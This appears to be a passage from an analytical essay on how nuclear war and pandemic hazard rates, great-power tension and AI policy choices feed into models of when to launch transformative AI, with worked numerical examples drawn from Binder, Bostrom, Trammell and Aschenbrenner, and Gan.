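The Cold War shows that tension can raise both risks without a war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* points out that the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades to gain a military advantage. Leaders were more likely to see hostile intent in accidents and false alarms when relations were bad. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Convention.

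A war would add to the pressure on states to develop or use biological weapons. The United States set up a formal biological weapons programme in 1943, and its centre at Camp Detrick employed some 4,000 people, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that Germany used biological weapons against animals in the First World War and that Japan used plague in China in the Second. It warns that another great-power war could again tempt states to use such weapons.

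The link is probably weaker than these cases suggest. The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1925, in peacetime, and the United States gave up its own in 1969, during the nuclear arms race. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes a clear trend away from biological weapons among large states after the Convention, even though the Cold War continued for well over a decade. Lone attackers may account for much of the biological risk, and the risk they pose depends little on relations between the United States and China. Hostility should therefore raise the rates for state programmes, crises and false warnings much more than the rate for lone attackers.

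Tension might even reduce some risks. Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, suggests that rival states may invest more in defences, and that a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere. He was so unsure of the net effect that he left tension short of war out of his numerical model. He put the chance that war causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1% to 2%, with almost all of that risk coming from weapons not yet invented.

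Governments can also neglect one danger because another preoccupies them. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, argues that Western governments focused too much on the size of a weapon's explosion. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets for biological weapons, and by 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous".

### One catastrophe leading to another

A government might blame an epidemic on a rival and retaliate. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus 2015) finds that some supposed biological attacks never happened or have little evidence behind them, so such an accusation could be false. During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease, and Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 describe the evidence as fabricated. In 2020, American and Chinese officials each suggested that the other country was responsible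 for COVID-19. Neither dispute led to a nuclear attack.

Human-caused epidemics probably add little to the nuclear rate. Suppose epidemics of this kind that kill more than 100,000 people occur at a rate of 0.4% a year, the central estimate for late 2026, and that one in a hundred of them, which is a guess, leads to a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million. This would add 0.004 percentage points a year, about a fiftieth of the experts' nuclear baseline. Nuclear forecasts already cover wars from every cause, so only the part of the 0.004 points that comes from AI should be added to the baseline.

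A nuclear war could also cause an epidemic by destroying hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories. Troop movements in 1918 helped spread an influenza that killed more people than the fighting did. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, such an epidemic usually wouldn't change the number of catastrophes counted, because the war would already have crossed it. It would matter for a smaller war, or in a model that counts only extinction. Clare estimates that if a great-power war happens, the chance of a follow-up disaster causing extinction is about one in 10,000. He thinks few wars would leave humanity vulnerable to such a disaster without killing everyone, and he expects recovery to be fairly quick.

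### How a war could delay AI

AI depends heavily on Taiwanese chips, so a war over Taiwan could postpone the AI transition. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasts for usually leaving this out or assuming that any such war would be about AI. It cites prediction markets that gave a 37% chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030, somewhat above the 25% from the nuclear experts surveyed in 2024. Estimates of the damage vary widely. In one, other manufacturers catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, in 20 months, while in another, world production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

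*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past that year at 75%. Together these give a 30% chance that war causes a delay past 2042, which would lower an 80% forecast that ignored war to 56%. The paper's <1% forecast looks far too low after the AI progress of 2026, and faster progress also leaves less time for a war to come first. If the risk of war is spread evenly over the period, the 40% implies about a 13% chance of a severe war in the next five years.

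These figures cover conventional wars too. A nuclear war that hit chip factories, power grids and data centres would probably cause a longer delay, but a distant regional war might cause almost none. During this year's war with Iran, Epoch AI calculated that power prices in Asia, which had risen by about 70%, would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories.

A timing model that draws the dates of a war and the AI transition independently will produce some implausible histories, in which AI arrives on schedule a year after Taiwan's chip factories are destroyed. The model should delay the AI date whenever a war comes first, and apply the remaining annual hazards over the extra years. Five more years at 0.5% a year would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk. The extra time might not help safety research much. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the war, they might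 respond with secret crash programmes and attacks on each other's data centres.

### AI as a risk factor

The broadest argument for linking these hazards comes from Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. They argue that AI can play this role long before anyone builds human-level AI, and they draw a diagram of the causal paths. Besides the misuse of AI to design pathogens, it includes two that affect several hazards at once:

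- **Rivalry between states.** Competition over AI raises the chance of a great-power war, which raises both nuclear and biological risk. It also diverts money and attention from other dangers.
- **Information.** Recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media spread falsehoods and erode trust, so fewer people follow public health advice in a pandemic.

The information path could also make a false accusation after an epidemic more dangerous. Convincing fake evidence would support the accusation, and others would be less likely to believe the accused government's genuine evidence of its innocence.

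Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't quantify these paths and deliberately say little about AI's benefits. Their diagram is useful for finding terms a model has left out, but it can't show whether AI raises total risk.

Later work has mostly added more connections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that competitive pressure makes accidents worse and that coordination failures block shared safeguards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia adds that states keep their military AI secret, so rivals assume the worst and race to match the capabilities they imagine.

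Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that important institutions relying on the same AI models or infrastructure may fail at the same time. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared fault, both fail at once about 5% of the time. A government would run this risk if it used one AI model to analyse both missile warnings and disease outbreaks. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step in a chain is not evidence for the whole chain. This is a good reason not to apply a large multiplier to the hazard rates just because each step is plausible.

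### A calm world and a tense one

A simple example shows how much a shared cause changes the results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coming decades will be tense, with a combined rate of 2% a year for nuclear wars and pandemics that kill more than 10 million people. Otherwise they will be calm, with a combined rate of 0.5%. The mean rate is

$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 0.8\%$$

These are round numbers, and higher than most of the forecasts discussed so far. The fourfold gap between the two worlds is plausible, since the median nuclear expert would roughly triple the forecast if Russia and the United States fought.

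The chance of getting through ten years without either disaster is

$$0.2\,e^{-0.2} + 0.8\,e^{-0.05} = 92.5\%$$

A constant rate of 0.8% gives $e^{-0.08}$, or 92.3%. Ignoring the shared cause changes the answer by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the rates themselves. The difference grows over longer periods:

| Period | Survival, tense or calm world | Survival, constant 0.8% |
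|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| 50 years | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 years | 51.2% | 44.9% |
| 200 years | 29.8% | 20.2% |

When the rates are low, the gap is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)\,e^{-\bar{h}t}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean rate and $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is its variance across the two worlds. At first the gap grows with the square of time, so it is tiny over a decade. All this assumes that a tense world stays tense. If tension came and went every few years, most long periods would contain a similar mixture of the two, and survival would be close to the constant-rate figure.

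The shared cause matters more to someone worried about suffering both catastrophes. If each hazard accounts for half of the combined rate in both worlds, the chance of at least one nuclear war and at least one pandemic above the threshold within ten years is 0.23%, compared with 0.15% if both rates were constant and independent. This 50% increase doesn't include the possibility of one disaster causing the other. The increase matters for decisions about food reserves, hospitals and anything else that both disasters would strain at once.

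**Learning from quiet years.** If the world might be either tense or calm, ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that it is calm. They lower the probability of a tense world from 20% to 17.7%, and the expected annual rate from 0.80% to 0.77%. After 50 quiet years, the expected rate would be 0.66%. If the rate were known to be 0.8%, quiet years would not change the estimate. Evidence about one hazard also bears on the other, so a decade without a nuclear war slightly lowers the estimate for pandemics, from 0.40% to 0.39% a year.

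Real history is about as uninformative. Great powers have fought about two wars a century over the past 500 years, and 80,000 Hours calculates that at that rate, the roughly 80 years without one since 1945 had a 20% chance of happening. The long peace is some evidence that such wars have become rarer, but it could also be luck. Observing politics directly is far more useful, because learning that the world was tense would immediately raise the annual estimate from 0.8% to 2%.

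### When AI policy changes the hazards

In the example, the chance of a tense world is fixed at 20%, but AI policy can change it. This is the most important dependence for timing decisions, because a government choosing when to launch AI is usually also choosing how to behave toward its rivals in the meantime.

**Speeding up.** Besides shortening decision times and raising the stakes over Taiwan, a race would make the balance of power harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states could disagree about which was stronger and both expect to win. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing leaves less time and effort for calming crises and negotiating agreements. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI could also ease conflicts over scarce resources and help states verify agreements. Most of these benefits would come from AI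 near or after the transition, whereas the dangers of racing start earlier.

Centralising AI could lower the biological hazard while raising the nuclear one. If one national project controlled all the strongest models and released no weights, lone attackers would find it harder to get help with a pathogen. But rivals would have a clearer target to fear, and so a stronger motive for preventive war. Open-weight models from other countries would still be available, which would limit the reduction in biological risk. An international project might avoid some of the nuclear danger, though Rendall and colleagues note that such proposals face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans for international control of atomic energy.

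Slowing AI development has no single effect on these risks either. An agreement with inspections could reduce hostility between rivals, but a pause they suspected was fake could increase it. Restrictions on new models might slow vaccine design as well as weapons development.

The next table applies the calm and tense rates to three policies. The probabilities of a tense world are invented. The last column is the sum of the mean annual rates until the transition.

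| Policy | Chance of a tense world | Mean annual rate | Years until transition | Accumulated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 0.95% | 5 | 4.75 points |
| Slowdown by agreement | 10% | 0.65% | 7 | 4.55 points |
| Pause that rivals distrust | 40% | 1.1% | 7 | 7.7 points |

At a fixed annual rate of 0.8%, the two extra years would add 1.6 percentage points of risk under either kind of delay. In this example, the agreed slowdown instead has 0.2 points less risk than the race, even though it lasts longer, while the distrusted pause has almost 3 points more. The probabilities could easily be wrong, but how much waiting changes the risk depends on them as much as on the length of the wait. An analyst therefore needs a separate hazard curve for each policy, covering all the years until the transition and not just the years that a delay adds.

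## Putting changing hazard rates into a model of AI timing

The hazard curve for each policy has to count the same kind of loss as the timing model it goes into. Getting there from estimates for separate routes takes four steps:

1. Convert every rate to the severity the model uses.
2. Decide whether each multiplier changes with the calendar or with AI capability.
3. Add up the routes and integrate the total up to the transition.
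4. Vary the inputs to see which ones move the best launch date.

Even for a short delay, integrating the changing hazard rate can give a different result from multiplying today's rate by the length of the delay. If the total rate rises evenly from 0.2% a year now to 0.6% in ten years, moving the transition from year 5 to year 7 adds 0.88 percentage points of risk. Using today's rate for both years would give only 0.4 percentage points.

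### Converting severity

Binder's launch rule counts only extinction, so the rate of a lesser catastrophe has to be multiplied by the chance that it would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' nuclear forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply that this chance is 1 in 500 for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

Suppose AI raises the annual rate of catastrophes on this scale by 0.05 percentage points, which would roughly double the superforecasters' nuclear rate. The table shows how this affects Binder's launch date if the background rate is otherwise 0.1%, launch risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year.

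| Share of catastrophes that count as extinction | Added to the background rate | Best launch comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.0001 points | 4 days |
| 1 in 10 | 0.005 points | 6 months |
| All | 0.05 points | 4 years |

The share in the first column matters far more than any plausible error in AI's multiplier. One in 500 may be too low, because nuclear experts thought extinction much more likely than superforecasters did. An analyst who also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation should use a higher share, but there is little evidence on how much higher it should be.

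Bostrom's model counts deaths among people now alive, so the hazard rate has to be multiplied by the average share of people killed. Bostrom allows launch risk to be read the same way, as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader objected that killing 97% of people for certain then counts the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. That objection is fair if you care whether humanity survives, so it's worth reporting the extinction rate alongside the expected deaths.

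### Binder's rule with a changing rate

To let the background rate change, replace the constant $d$ with $h(t)$ in Binder's derivation. The acceptable launch risk then changes over time:

$$r^*(t) = \frac{h(t)}{L + h(t)}$$

If safety work cuts launch risk by 10% a year, doubling the annual extinction rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the acceptable launch risk from about 1% to 2%. If launch risk starts at 20%, the best launch date moves from year 30 to year 23.

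| Safety progress per year | Best launch at 0.1% | Best launch at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 46 | Year 33 |
| 10% | Year 30 | Year 23 |
| 20% | Year 18 | Year 15 |

The shift in the launch date is close to the time safety work takes to halve launch risk, which is $\ln 2 / L$, or about seven years when $L$ is 10% a year. Slow safety progress therefore makes the launch date much more sensitive to errors in the background rate. The shift doesn't depend on the initial launch risk, provided that risk is above both thresholds.

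A rate that keeps rising has a larger effect. If the extinction rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every ten years, the best time to launch the AI is year 18, when the launch itself carries a 3.3% risk, and the chance of a good ending is 93.3%. Someone who assumed the rate would stay at 0.1% would wait until year 30 and lower that chance to 89.5%.

### When there are several good launch dates

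The launch rule shows only whether waiting a little longer helps. If the hazard rises and later falls, launching may look right at the start of the dangerous period, wrong just after that period ends, and right again many years later. This could happen with biological weapons if AI helps attackers first and defences catch up later.

Suppose the extinction rate is 0.1% a year, jumps to 1% in year 10, and later returns to 0.1%. No forecast in the earlier sections supports a rate as high as 1%, but it makes the effect easy to see. Launch risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. By year 10 it is 7.4%, below the 9.1% that is acceptable at the 1% extinction rate, so under the rule it is better to launch at once. When the extinction rate returns to 0.1%, the acceptable risk drops back to 1%, and it is better to wait until year 30.

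| Length of the dangerous period | Good ending, launch in year 10 | Good ending, launch in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 5 years | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| 10 years | 91.7% | 87.8% |

Both dates are local optima, meaning that each is better than the dates just before and after it. To choose between dates $t_1$ and $t_2$, compare everything that happens in between. Launching at the later date is better if

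$$\frac{1 - r(t_2)}{1 - r(t_1)} > \exp\left(\int_{t_1}^{t_2} h(u)\,du\right)$$

The left side is the gain from a safer launch, and the right side is the loss from background hazards. In this example, delaying the launch from year 10 to year 30 is worthwhile only if the background hazards over those years add up to less than about 6.6 percentage points.

An analyst should calculate the chance of a good outcome for every possible launch date, because a program that stops at the first date when launch risk is acceptable could choose the wrong one. Comparing the dates also requires a forecast of when the danger will end, which is usually harder than estimating the current hazard rate.

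### Why Bostrom's model hardly moves

A 1% yearly chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity adds only 0.1 percentage points to the 2.5% annual mortality that Bostrom assumes. With an initial launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, this addition shortens the best delay before launch from about eight months to a little over four. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is more than nine years, and it also shortens by about four months.

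Bostrom's doubling of mortality is a far larger change, since producing it would take a 25% chance every year of an event that kills a tenth of humanity. The earlier table of pause lengths applies if AGI is available immediately. The table below gives the best pause lengths if AGI arrives later, first with mortality unchanged and then doubled.

| Time until AGI | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
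|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.4 months → 3.6 months | 1.3 years → 1.3 years | 2.2 years → 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 3.6 months → 3.6 months | 1.3 years → 1.3 years | 1.3 years → 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 3.6 months → 3.6 months | 11.1 months → 3.6 months | 1.3 years → 1.1 years |

Five of the nine entries don't change, mainly because of how Bostrom models safety progress. Once AGI exists, safety work cuts launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. Many of the best pauses end when one of these phases does, because progress is so much slower in the next. A higher death rate shortens such a pause only if it is high enough that part of the faster phase is no longer worth waiting for.

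Bostrom planned a version of the model that minimises existential risk but left it for future work, so the paper can't show how changing hazard rates would affect that version's results.

Models of how much to spend on AI safety are also insensitive to other risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that other existential risks could enter his model through the discount factor, the weight on future life, and would hardly affect the results if they are small. In his baseline case, adding a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes for ten years lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 15.7%. The same added risk moves the launch date in Binder's model by seven years.

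### Calendar time or AI capability

A hazard that depends only on the date is the same in 2032 however fast AI develops, while slower development postpones a hazard that depends on what AI can do. Most routes to catastrophe depend on both the date and AI capability.

| Input | Mainly follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility between great powers | Calendar | It depends on politics, though an AI race can worsen it |
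| AI in nuclear warning systems | Calendar | Militaries take years to test and buy new systems |
| Help with biological weapons | Capability, after a lag | Attackers need access to a good enough model and time to use it |
| Vaccines, DNA screening and clean air | Calendar | Trials, laws and construction take time |
| Preventive war over AI | Capability | Fear grows as a rival nears a decisive lead |

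Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level in year 5 and the transition in year 8. The annual hazard is 0.1% before the dangerous level and 0.5% once AI reaches it, but better defences will cut the 0.5% to 0.3% from year 7. The accumulated hazard up to the transition is:

| Plan | Hazard follows capability | Hazard follows the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Two-year slowdown before the dangerous level | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
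| Two-year pause after reaching it | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

If the hazard depends on AI capability, the early slowdown lowers total exposure because defences are ready when dangerous AI arrives, while the later pause raises it because the world spends two more years with dangerous AI. A model that ties the hazard to the calendar date instead would treat the two delays identically, so someone relying on it could reject a slowdown that would have helped.

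The benefit of the early slowdown depends on those defences. If the dangerous rate stayed at 0.5%, the slowdown would add 0.2 points and the later pause would add 1 point. The slowdown also has to cover everyone close to the frontier, because if one company stops and its competitors don't, AI reaches the dangerous level just as soon.

### When faster progress lowers total risk

If each level of technology carries its own hazard, moving through the levels faster leaves less time for something to go wrong at each one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this argument. They write the hazard rate as $\delta(A)$, where $A$ is the level of technology, and add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

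$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed of progress at each level, so doubling it halves the risk from that level. The annual hazard may still rise in the short run, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner.

A temporary burst of progress helps only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total area under the hazard curve to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run. Stopping technology at today's level for good would also make catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a setback that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

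They also explain why technology might become safer. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption, so a government that weighs the two sensibly will spend more on safety. The hazard can then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping forward ten years at once raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

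The result depends on safety measures speeding up along with everything else. In a counterexample, the hazard is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t = (1 + t)^{-2}$ represents protective policies that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as $(1 + t)^{0.5}$, the total area under the hazard curve is 2, so the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as $(1 + t)^{1.5}$, the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

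That counterexample resembles the biological case, where AI can improve pathogen design faster than governments can build vaccine factories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up some technologies and not others may raise risk. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that slower is always safer, but it can't show that faster AI lowers nuclear or biological risk. To find out whether it does, an analyst still has to decide which clock each route follows.

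The argument is also weaker for risk that comes from developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let this risk grow with the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. With policy held fixed, faster progress lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, has no effect if it equals 1, and raises total risk if it is above 1. A $\zeta$ above 1 would mean that running two risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after the other. Better policy can make faster progress helpful even when $\zeta$ is somewhat above 1.

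### Pauses with state and step hazards

AI development carries both state risk and step risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates them in a model of how a pause affects the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. State hazard comes from having a model in use, and step hazard from each advance to a stronger one. With $F$ for capability and $K_s$ for safety knowledge, the total hazard is

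$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-K_s}$$

Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases total state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged. A complete pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. It carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To isolate the effect of timing, Gan considers a pause in which safety research achieves nothing:

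$$\text{change in risk} = \text{exposure while waiting} - \text{exposure saved after resuming}$$

A pause can lower the total risk because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing during it, so the laboratory then moves through the later, more dangerous levels of AI faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the area under the hazard curve, but the faster progress afterward removes 0.201, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because it holds AI at a more dangerous level.

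How developers slow down also matters. If the laboratory spends 7.7% of its computing power on making AI more capable, instead of 50%, development takes 30 months. When safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, whereas a full pause at the start lowers it.

The early-pause result depends on step hazard growing in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, rapid catch-up after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit. This is the usual worry about a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities once a pause ends.

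Nuclear and biological risks need a third term in this model, because safety research on AI doesn't reduce them. Their effect is small in Gan's scenario. A 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about five months, because the laboratory partly catches up. A background hazard of 0.5% a year adds about 0.002 to the area over those five months. The hazard would have to be roughly 40% a year to cancel the benefit of the pause.

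The background hazard matters more when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of losing control were 5%, which is within the range of medians from surveys of AI researchers, a background hazard of about 1.5% a year would be enough. That is well above the rates for catastrophes that kill more than ten million people, but a severe crisis between great powers could raise the hazard to that level.

A pause could create such a crisis if rivals suspect each other of cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) extends the model to two countries, one six months behind the other. If both pause, the country behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because computing power would have grown. The chance of a preventive attack should therefore rise during a long pause, unless inspections improve.

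### What a reviewer should check

Adding rates with different death thresholds is the easiest error to find, because every rate should come with a number of deaths. For example, adding 0.3% a year for human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people to 0.24% for nuclear wars that kill more than 10 million gives 0.54%. With a threshold of 10 million deaths for both, the total is only about 0.26% using Righetti's range for death tolls, and somewhat more using the tournament's estimates.

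A model may implicitly count every catastrophe as an extinction. The reviewer should check whether it includes the probability that a catastrophe causes extinction. If it doesn't, it has in effect set that probability to 1, and its estimate of AI's effect on the launch date may be hundreds of times too large.

A timing model can count AI's effects twice if its baseline forecast already includes them, but it can also double-count through its estimate of launch risk. Surveys about "existential risk from AI" may include people using AI to make a pathogen, which Jones lists as one form of the risk. If a modeller uses such a survey for launch risk and also raises the background rate for AI-assisted attacks, the same attacks appear in both. Because waiting lowers launch risk in the model but adds background risk, those attacks then count both for and against waiting. Attacks that are possible before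 the transition belong only in the background rate.

Some analyses include only the ways AI raises the risk. The tournament experts' baselines are 0.11% a year for severe natural pandemics and 0.14% for engineered ones. If AI doubles the engineered rate, the total rises by 56%. If AI-improved defences also cut both rates by 30%, the total rises by only 9%. A reviewer should ask what evidence would have led to a multiplier below 1, and be equally suspicious of a model that counts only vaccines and better warning.

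The last check is what happens to each hazard after the transition. If an annual rate $h_1$ remains after a successful launch, the acceptable launch risk over a fixed period becomes

$$r^*(t) = \frac{h(t) - h_1(t)}{L + h(t) - h_1(t)}$$

If safe AI removes only half of a 0.2% hazard, the acceptable launch risk is 1% instead of 2%, and the best launch date in the earlier example returns from year 23 to year 30. The assumption that safe AI ends a danger can matter even more when the danger comes from AI itself. In Gan's two-country model, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, but a 79% chance if the other country's project stays dangerous until it finishes too.
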